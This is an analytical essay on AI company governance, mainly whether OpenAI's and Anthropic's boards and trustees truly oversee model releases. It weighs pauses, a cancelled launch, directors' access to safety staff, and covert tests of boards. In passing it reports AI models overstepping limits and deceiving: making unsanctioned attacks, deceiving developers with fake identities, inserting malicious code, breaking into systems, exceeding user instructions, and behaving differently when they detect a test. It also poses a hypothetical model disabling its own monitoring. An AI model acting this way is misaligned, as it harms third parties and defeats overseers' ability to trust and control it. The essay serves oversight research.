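OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week training pause that had followed the Hugging Face incident. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September.

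The pause was clearly expensive, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how expensive. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts' estimates that investigating the Hugging Face incident used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, which is separate from the cost of the pause. Forlini also reports that work on customer-facing products continued, so the pause did not directly interrupt sales. Outsiders can't calculate how late Astra was because the timing of its release was unclear before the slowdown.

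There are several other explanations for the slowdown:

- **OpenAI's own rules.** The Preparedness Framework already required a halt at this danger level.
- **Politics.** TechSpot notes that the announcement of 18 August came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.
- **Staff.** Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that even more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several senior safety staff had recently gone.
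- **Investors and officials.** The same article notes that OpenAI was preparing for an expected stock market listing and dealing with a new, voluntary federal review of models. It had reasons to look careful to both audiences.

The first explanation counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because a company can rewrite its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. OpenAI was also about to rewrite its framework and could have removed the halt beforehand, but it applied the halt first. This is evidence that somebody at the company took the rule seriously, but it doesn't show who.

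The public record suggests that executives decided on the pause. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention neither the board nor the SSC. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the pause to reporters, and Altman defended it on X. OpenAI did say that the SSC would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a related matter. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved it afterwards or merely heard about it. What OpenAI has published is compatible with all three possibilities, which would lead to very different judgments of the directors.

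Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, regarded the pause as a good sign. Axios reports her argument that pacing development means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not delaying for a fixed period. If that is right, the length of a pause is a poor measure of its quality. A two-week pause that ends when a model passes a demanding test would be worth more than a two-month pause that ends because the launch date has arrived. It would help to know which result would have made OpenAI extend the pause, and whether any board member asked about this.

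A company that doesn't pause is not necessarily careless either. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic also argues in its safety framework that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards went ahead. A genuine board might accept that argument after examining it, while a ceremonial board could use it to excuse any launch. To distinguish them, an observer could check whether the directors had decided beforehand what evidence would make them pause even if rivals did not.

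### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first version of Astra, by late September. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

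This case is easier to assess than the August slowdown because the company gave up a planned launch. The news broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. The loss was smaller than that of a full cancellation, though, because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model.

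Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but countered that investors had started to react badly to talk of unsafe models. A better alternative explanation is that the company wanted to avoid complaints. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad assistant as well as a dangerous one, so even a company that cared only about sales might hold it back. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if the model had been excellent for paying customers and dangerous only to other people.

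No board role is documented here either. Jain is a manager, and the public explanation was about test results, not a decision by directors. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that safety test results can lead OpenAI to cancel a launch. If Jain's team recommended against release and the executives agreed, the directors may not have had a decision to make.

Jackson also points out that on the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published worrying results for GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

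OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite four weeks earlier. In its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The tests were different, so both sets of results could be accurate. But anyone judging the board should ask what the SSC knew when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as well as when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies publicise the launches they stop more readily than the doubts they overrule, so an observer who looks only at cancellations will see the most favourable part of the board's record.

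### Models for selected customers

OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first only to a small group of testers. The restriction affected a business that mattered to the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was counting on income from defensive cybersecurity and had put those sales near the top of its new revenue chief's agenda. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

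Anthropic had made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations in April 2026, for similar reasons. In June it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Restricted access is harder to interpret than a delay because it can suit a company commercially. Powerful models need a lot of computing power, and a developer that is short of it can serve only some customers anyway. Early access also flatters large clients, and a model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention. Looking at who gets access can help separate these motives. A company limited only by computing power would favour the customers who pay most, whereas one restricting access for safety would favour those with the most important systems to defend, including some that pay little,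 and would keep the limits after getting more computing power.

Mythos Preview is the only case in which people who oversee Anthropic reportedly played a part. Anthropic's trustees are said to have encouraged the restriction. If they did, they learned about the model early enough to give advice, which can't be shown for most overseers. But the trustees choose directors and cannot block a release. Their encouragement is also weak evidence of influence if executives already favoured the restriction, as they may well have. Evidence that the trustees had asked for tighter limits than management proposed, and got them, would be much stronger. The reported account also doesn't cover what Anthropic's directors did.

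### The open-weight delay of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. About a week before the planned launch, Altman announced on X that the team needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in early August.

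OpenAI's reason for the delay was plausible, because a company cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point, writing that this model "can't be deprecated". The delay probably cost OpenAI little directly, since it was giving the model away and the launch slipped by only a few weeks. OpenAI would have made much the same announcement if the model had simply been unfinished.

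Altman's post did not credit the board. However, the delay fell between September 2024, when the SSC gained its power to postpone launches, and Kolter's testimony, so it could be one of the two that the SSC formally requested. If so, it would be evidence about the directors, even though the public saw it at the time as a chief executive's announcement.

| Case | What the company gave up | Another plausible explanation | Documented role for directors or trustees |
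|---|---|---|---|
| SSC's formal requests, by May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, the committee made them |
| Astra slowdown and training pause, August 2026 | Research time and computing power | Political pressure, staff departures | None in the decision; the SSC was to oversee the related investigation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned launch | The model was a poor product | None |
| Astra's cyber abilities, September 2026 | Some cybersecurity sales | Ordinary staged release | None |
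| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sales to most customers | Scarce computing power, publicity | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | A few weeks | The model was unfinished | None |

Kolter's testimony describes the best-documented board role in these cases, but no losses are known to have resulted. The cases with the best-documented losses, including the August pause, have no documented board role. Treating the testimony and the losses from the pause as evidence about a single case would describe an event that may never have happened.

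### A test in India that skipped review

A release that skips review can be as informative as one that a review stops. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (not a board of directors) that was supposed to review new models before anyone outside the companies used them. But Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it.

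TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the Musk trial that the model in this episode did not itself present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." The test did no known harm, but her concern about precedent is sound, because people who can ignore a rule when the danger is small may also ignore it when a dangerous model is worth more money.

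*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) also covers a separate attempt to avoid review. Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Murati said under oath that he was not telling the truth. She now runs a rival AI company, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in making OpenAI look careless. Campbell also conceded, in what she called a speculative opinion, that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

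Both episodes show why it matters whether review is compulsory in practice, but they don't show that today's SSC is ineffective, since they took place before it existed. Kolter's committee can delay a model that reaches it for final review, but its requests would be little use if executives could decide that a particular test, partner or country did not count as a release. An inspector could check whether models bypass review by comparing the date people outside the company first used each model with the date the committee reviewed it. Even one model released before its review would weaken the evidence from many that were reviewed first.

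### Why a strong board may never use its veto

A count of a board's refusals may also miss plans that executives held back because they expected the directors to reject them. Suppose executives at a developer consider ten risky launches, each worth $100 million to the company if the board approves it and costing $20 million in wasted preparation if the board refuses. If the executives know how likely the board is to refuse, they gain on average by proposing any launch with less than an 83% chance of refusal.

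| Chance that the board refuses | Launches proposed | Expected refusals | Expected risky launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest and strongest boards both have no refusals on record, and the board that refuses most often is only moderately strict. The last column distinguishes all three boards, but outsiders can't fill it in because they don't know which launches were risky or which plans executives abandoned.

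Executives sometimes misjudge their directors and have to learn what the board will reject, so even a strict board should occasionally refuse something. A board that has never refused anything, under any executive, has given nobody a reason to expect a refusal. If refusals are rare because executives anticipate them, they should be more common in a committee's first years, or after a new chief executive arrives, than later. The dates of the SSC's two formal requests would therefore be useful even without the names of the models.

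The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to detect this kind of influence from outside. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board 19 days before OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. Executives may have withdrawn the model because they expected harder questions from the directors, or because of the test results alone, and the public announcement would have been the same in either case.

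### Records that would reveal an unused veto

Company records could show whether executives fear the board or ignore it. The most direct evidence would be a draft launch plan that executives changed before it reached the directors, together with messages explaining the change. A message such as "the committee won't accept this without another round of tests" would show that the directors had influenced a decision they never formally considered. It would be more convincing if the sender had wanted to launch sooner, because a manager who favoured more testing might use the committee as an excuse.

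An investigator could also compare decisions that go to the committee with similar ones that don't. If executives demand thorough tests before public launches, which the SSC reviews, but are much more relaxed about models that only employees use, the committee is probably making a difference. If they are equally careful with both, they would probably be careful without the committee. The comparison works only if the two kinds of decision carry similar risks. Outsiders also don't know exactly which decisions the SSC has authority over. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract language that defines "safety and security" decisions, as well as the document in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers.

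It would also help to know what questions the directors asked. If the committee requested a test and executives withdrew the model themselves after a bad result, the minutes would show no refusal, even though the directors had caused the withdrawal. If the engineers had already scheduled the test, they deserve the credit.

OpenAI could disclose much of this without revealing anything useful to attackers. Its agreement with California requires an annual public report on progress toward its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted that report to explain when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delayed releases. OpenAI could make Kolter's testimony much more informative by giving, for each delay, the planned date, the actual date, the general type of risk and which body first asked for more time.

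### Whether a company should make the decision at all

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but worries that the decision was left to OpenAI. A developer earns more when it has the best model on the market, and its rivals can exploit any delay. Jackson adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its models, and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed medical data. Jackson therefore thinks governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because one responsible decision doesn't guarantee that OpenAI, let alone another company, will act responsibly next time.

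Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman urged American lawmakers in June to reject mandatory government approval before release and to pay for testing by the Commerce Department instead. However, OpenAI has backed a Californian bill on independent safety assessments and says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. There are real objections to compulsory approval, including that officials may know less about a model than its developer and may take months over a decision that needs days.

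This dispute affects how much weight the delays deserve as evidence. A company that wants to avoid compulsory approval benefits from showing that it can restrain itself, so well-publicised caution in August and September 2026 had a political value it would have lacked in a quieter year. There is less reason to suspect a political motive behind delays that OpenAI never announced, such as those Kolter mentioned only when questioned in court.

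If governments took over release decisions, a delay would reveal little about the directors, because even a ceremonial board would have to obey a refusal. Observers would have to look at choices the regulator left to the company, such as whether the board held back a model that officials had approved or sent them a damaging test result they had not requested. The board would still oversee training and internal use, where a model can do harm before anyone applies to release it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have stopped them.

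## What does direct contact between safety staff and directors show?

Directors can hold back a dangerous model only if they learn of the danger in time, and most of what they learn comes from executives who may want to launch it. Directors who also talk to the people testing the model have a second source of information. But a company can arrange these conversations just for show, so an observer needs to know what the directors could see and ask, and whether anything changed afterwards.

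### How a second source helps

Suppose a tester's finding must go through three people to reach the board, and each reports a serious problem 80% of the time. The directors then hear about it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they also talk to testers, and would learn of the problem that way half the time, their chance of hearing about it rises to 76%.

The second source also makes silence more reassuring. If one launch in ten has a serious problem and executives don't report one, directors should still put the chance of a serious problem at about 5%. If the testers don't report one either, the chance drops below 3%.

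These figures hold only if the two sources fail independently. A tester who fears punishment for contradicting an executive will keep quiet about the same problems the executive left out, so the second source adds little.

### Five levels of access

| Level of access | What directors can learn from it | How easy it is to stage |
|---|---|---|
| A line on the organisation chart from the head of safety to the board | Nothing until somebody uses it | Very easy |
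| Scheduled briefings with executives present | What staff will say in front of their managers | Easy, because executives can agree the slides beforehand |
| Private sessions | Doubts that staff would not raise in front of their managers | Fairly easy if executives choose who attends |
| Unedited documents | What testers wrote before anyone summarised it | Hard, because somebody would have to alter the records |
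| Board control over the head of safety's hiring, pay and removal | Bad news from someone whose career doesn't depend on the chief executive | Hard, unless the directors approve whatever the chief executive proposes |

A ceremonial board can meet the first two levels with almost no effort. Even at the few banks whose risk officers reported to the board before the financial crisis, the reporting line alone doesn't show whether an officer ever used it to bring the directors bad news.

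Private sessions are more useful if the directors choose whom to meet, because a chief executive could send a contented employee who repeats the official briefing. Directors could pick names from the list of people who tested the model, including someone who has since moved to another team.

Unedited documents pose a different problem because there are too many to read, but directors can check a sample. Suppose managers summarised 400 test findings for the board and softened 20 of them. A director who compares ten randomly chosen summaries with the testers' original notes has a 40% chance of finding at least one softened summary. With 50 summaries, the chance is 94%. At half an hour each, 50 comparisons take 25 hours, which is a lot for a part-time director but less than a week's work for an assistant.

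Banking regulators already recommend the last level. In its 2015 principles on corporate governance, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision advised that the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of a bank's chief risk officer, and that the bank should publicly disclose a removal. An AI developer could adopt the rule with few changes. Outsiders would learn the most from it if a chief executive tried to replace a head of safety and the directors refused.

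### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. In May 2026, the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched video depositions from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had voted to dismiss him. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media rather than from the company's leaders, according to the Daily Journal.

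She also testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Piedmont Exedra reported the next day that McCauley told the court directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. In an interview two years earlier, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Toner said that inaccurate information made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the company's safety processes worked.

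The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, citing the journalist Ronan Farrow, reports that Toner found out by asking for the paperwork.

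If this is accurate, it shows why documents matter more than briefings. A director who accepted the spoken assurance would have had no reason to doubt it, and the minutes would have recorded that the board asked about safety approvals and received a satisfactory answer.

Altman denies deceiving the board. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who became directors after Altman's dismissal, had replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in 2024. They said that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen, and that the model behind it had already been available for eight months when the company launched the chatbot, according to The Decoder's summary in *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

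That is a fair answer about ChatGPT. In November 2022 the launch may have looked like a new way to use an old model, even though in hindsight it seems an obvious thing to tell a board about. But the answer doesn't address the GPT-4 approvals, where the directors allegedly received false information about a safety check.

The new board also hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board rather than to concerns about product safety or security. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

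The review and the testimony conflict less than they seem to, because directors can stop trusting what they hear about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale also found that the old board accurately stated its reasons when it publicly accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the directors. But OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check what the lawyers concluded about the GPT-4 approvals.

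Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Toner and McCauley took part in Altman's failed dismissal, Altman has his reputation to protect, and Taylor and Summers had endorsed his return. Musk's lawyers, who presented the depositions, wanted the nonprofit's oversight to look weak. They also paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert on nonprofit governance. He was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, a standard that at least avoids outcome bias.

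Direct contact preceded a major decision in this case. Senior executives had expressed serious concerns about Altman before the vote, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, has said she told the board what she was seeing. But the directors were unprepared when employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them. WilmerHale found that they had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. They had apparently learned a good deal from a few executives but too little from everyone else, though talking to more people could also have exposed their plan.

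After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline can let a warning reach directors without going through an executive, but it is also easy to set up. To judge whether it does this in practice, outsiders would need to know who reads the reports and whether any have reached a director.

### Who helps the Safety and Security Committee?

The part-time directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) need other people to read test results and follow up on answers, but the committee has no publicly known dedicated staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain could identify hires only for grants and general operations. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive.

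The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. The restructuring agreements require the commercial company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract that sets out this support is not public. If the committee's helpers are on loan from the company, they may have to question managers who will later decide their promotions. Staff hired and paid by the Foundation would risk less by questioning those managers.

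The overlap between OpenAI's two boards also leaves the Foundation with only two directors who don't sit on the commercial board. If executives mislead that board, they mislead the Foundation's other nine directors too.

Some of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to *OpenAI Report Card*. On safety issues, directors of both boards must put the mission first, so the legal conflict is smaller than in ordinary business decisions. The ties could still affect how readily a director treats an awkward question as a safety issue.

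### Why Paul Christiano joined

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation announced that he would also attend the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He and the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, can therefore compare what the commercial directors hear with what safety staff tell them.

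In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. The figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the risk to grow.

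Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

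By that standard, his appointment is only a beginning. His background should help him notice what is missing from a test report, and he probably knows whom to ask. But if disasters are rare, results will be a poor guide to how well the SSC is working for decades, and most of what it does is private. Outsiders can't apply his standard to the committee unless it or its members disclose more.

The appointment also leaves the American government with less of Christiano's expertise for the work he knows best. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

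If Christiano resigned and said that executives had refused him documents or meetings, that would be much stronger evidence about the committee than his arrival was. If he stays and says nothing, he may have good access, or he may think he can do more from the inside.

### How close are Anthropic's trustees to its work?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has had trouble keeping its five seats filled. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two seats were empty until Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026, which left one vacant. The other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

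That vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job at the company affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can move into management, the remaining trustees have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives they are supposed to check.

A vacancy on Anthropic's board mattered more directly. In early October, loops found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force, so while the seat was empty, management could outvote the trust's directors if the three chosen by shareholders voted together.

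None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants the trust to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston wrote that the trustees might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about loss of control over AI less well. Trustees without a technical background in AI depend more on whoever explains the test results to them.

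Little is public about direct contact between safety staff and directors. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it said the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. It did not give the number of meetings or name the people who brief the trustees. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque.

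Even if the trustees knew about Claude Mythos Preview early enough to advise on it, they may not be able to count on hearing about the next model. The earlier charter entitled them to notice of a model's transfer, but this did not include a right to see test results before a release. Regular meetings with executives would also leave them at the second level of access, unless they can call in a tester and speak with them alone.

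### When access is good evidence

Letting a safety researcher meet a director for an hour takes little effort, so refusing makes most sense if somebody is worried about what the researcher would say. An observer can therefore learn more from a refusal than from a long series of meetings.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the difference between genuine and ceremonial boards. Suppose that over several years 90% of genuine boards and 70% of ceremonial ones meet safety staff privately. Among the boards that do, the meetings change a decision at 40% of the genuine ones and 5% of the ceremonial ones. Management refuses or withdraws access at 2% of companies with genuine boards and 20% of companies with ceremonial ones. At the remaining 8% and 10%, no director asks for access.

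| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief that oversight is genuine becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Directors met staff privately and a decision changed as a result | 10.3 | 91% |
| Directors met staff privately and no decision changed | 0.81 | 45% |
| No private meetings, and no director asked for one | 0.80 | 44% |
| Management refused or withdrew access | 0.10 | 9% |

Private meetings between safety staff and directors that never lead to anything are about as weak a sign of effective oversight as having no meetings. An observer who knows only that the meetings take place should raise a 50% belief that the board's oversight is effective to 56%.

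A change after a meeting may have another cause, of course, since the executives may already have decided on it.

Some refusals to let directors speak with safety staff are innocent. Lawyers may restrict conversations for a few weeks during an investigation, and a manager may reasonably object if a director interrupts junior engineers every day. A refusal is more worrying if it has no end date, if the executive whose conduct is in question made the decision, or if the directors accept it without asking why. A board that overrules a refusal gives stronger evidence of good oversight than one that never met resistance.

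Punishing staff for contacting directors is also a way of refusing contact. If OpenAI did warn Leopold Aschenbrenner for sending a memo to the board, a formal right to contact directors would not have reassured his colleagues much.

### Can directors get too close to safety staff?

Close contact can make directors dependent on the people they oversee. A director who talks to the head of safety every week may come to like them, adopt their assumptions and hesitate to ask whether their team missed something. Safety staff have their own interests, including their budgets and the success of their methods. A director who helps them design a test will also find it harder to judge later whether the test was any good.

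Direct contact can also interfere with management. Executives who learn that staff routinely go around them may share less with the board or include fewer people in sensitive discussions. Directors who start settling technical disputes are also managing the company, which leaves nobody to oversee how they do it.

These are real risks, but directors without direct contact also depend on others for information, namely executives who have a launch to complete. Directors could address both problems by hearing from more people, including staff who disagree with the head of safety, product managers, and outside evaluators who don't work for the safety or product teams. They could also change which director handles the contact every few years, and have someone who didn't help design a test review its results.

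Christiano's appointment raises this question in a mild form, because he once led part of the work he now oversees and may share blind spots with researchers trained in the same tradition. Having him on the SSC is probably still better than having nobody who understands that work, especially if the other members question him as closely as they question the company.

### What a company could disclose

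A company could let outsiders check much of this without publishing a test result, a weakness in a model or the name of an employee. A useful annual disclosure would include:

- **Meetings.** How often directors or trustees met safety staff without executives present, and who chose the staff.
- **Requests.** How many documents and interviews the directors asked for, how many management refused or delayed, and how long the delays lasted.
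- **Notice of launches.** How many days before each major release the directors received the test results, and whether they could see the originals.
- **Notice of incidents.** When staff first noticed each serious incident, and when a director first heard of it.
- **Support.** How many people work for the committee or trust, who pays them, and who decides their next job.
- **The head of safety.** Who approves this person's appointment, pay and removal, and whether the board has ever rejected a proposal.
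- **Effects.** How many decisions changed after staff spoke to directors, with the general type of risk in each case.

A company could inflate the number of meetings once anyone started scoring it. The dates and refusals are harder to manipulate because other records can contradict them. An outside evaluator bound by confidentiality could compare them with the company's messages. The company might have to withhold incident dates until engineers had fixed the weakness.

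## Can oversight be tested before anything goes wrong?

The tenant with the smoke alarm tested it without waiting for a fire. Airports, nuclear plants and banks also have too few disasters to learn from, so the authorities responsible for them stage tests. Some of the results have been embarrassing, which at least shows that it is possible to fail these tests.

### Covert tests at airports

Almost no airline passenger carries a bomb, so a screener can work for decades without learning whether they would notice one. The US Department of Homeland Security therefore sends undercover testers through checkpoints with mock explosives and weapons. ABC News reported in June 2015 that screeners had missed these items in 67 of 70 tests. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, lost the post within hours. The testers knew the weak points of the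 procedures, so screeners would probably have caught ordinary attackers more often.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Some airport X-ray machines now insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, which measures and helps maintain screeners' attention. A director who has read forty favourable safety assessments in a row may also need planted test cases to stay attentive.

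However, the weaknesses a test finds may go unfixed. The US Government Accountability Office (2019) reported in *Aviation Security* that TSA's covert testers had submitted nine weaknesses to a special process for resolving them since 2015, and that the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. A test of a board would also have to track what happened after the results came in.

### Timed drills at nuclear plants

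After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made plants rehearse emergencies. Staff are shown signs of a fictional accident and have 15 minutes to classify it, then another 15 to notify state and local authorities. They must also correctly advise whether people nearby should take shelter or leave. The commission publishes the share of these tasks that each plant completed accurately and on time over two years, and may add inspections if that share is below 90%.

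Most plants score well above 90%, so the figure is little help in deciding which is best, but it does identify a plant where warnings are passed on slowly. At OpenAI, a comparable figure would have shown how slowly news of the agents' message board spread.

### A planted finding for directors

A board version would combine the airport's secrecy with the nuclear plant's stopwatch. It could work as follows:

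1. The directors agree in writing that an outside organisation may test them at times of its choosing, perhaps twice a year.
2. The organisation and one or two trusted engineers write a realistic adverse finding. For example, a model due for launch in three weeks switched off its own monitoring in several test runs.
3. An engineer submits the finding through the usual channel. At OpenAI, that would start with the Safety Advisory Group.
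4. The organisation records when the finding reaches each person, how its wording changes on the way, what the directors ask, and whether they change the launch date.
5. It reveals the test before anyone informs a regulator or the public, or takes a step that would be expensive to reverse.

The organisation should decide what counts as a pass before the test, because hindsight will otherwise influence the grading. A pass might require that a director sees the original result within five days and that the launch stops until somebody has explained it. European bank supervisors already use a similar arrangement for computer security, called TIBER-EU, in which hired hackers attack a bank's live systems and only a small team inside the bank knows about the test.

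Suppose that a genuine board passes such a test 80% of the time and a ceremonial one 30% of the time. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the tests as independent. Three passes in a row then have a likelihood ratio of:

0.8³ / 0.3³ ≈ 19

That is about as much evidence as 331 years without a disaster. A single failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, which would lower the probability that oversight is genuine from 50% to 22%.

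The figures are unreliable if directors recognise the test. In April 2006 a TSA office emailed airport security staff a warning about possible covert tests and a description of the testers' methods. Similarly, the Government Accountability Office found in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) that nuclear plants had faced mock terrorist attacks with more guards or barriers than usual. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model.

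If a ceremonial board recognises half the tests and then behaves like a genuine one, its pass rate rises from 30% to 55%. The likelihood ratio for three passes drops from 19 to about 3, so three passes raise a 50% belief that the board is genuine only to about 75%. At the end of the year, the organiser can check for this by asking directors to guess which findings were fake. If they guess no better than chance, recognition was probably not a problem.

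Two other problems are harder to fix. The organiser stops the test before the company loses any money, so a board that passes by postponing a launch for a day could still give in during the third month of a real delay. Staff might also dismiss a genuine warning as another drill. To prevent this, everyone would have to treat a finding as real until the organiser tells them otherwise, and fake findings would have to be rare enough for people to follow that rule.

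### How bank supervisors run stress tests

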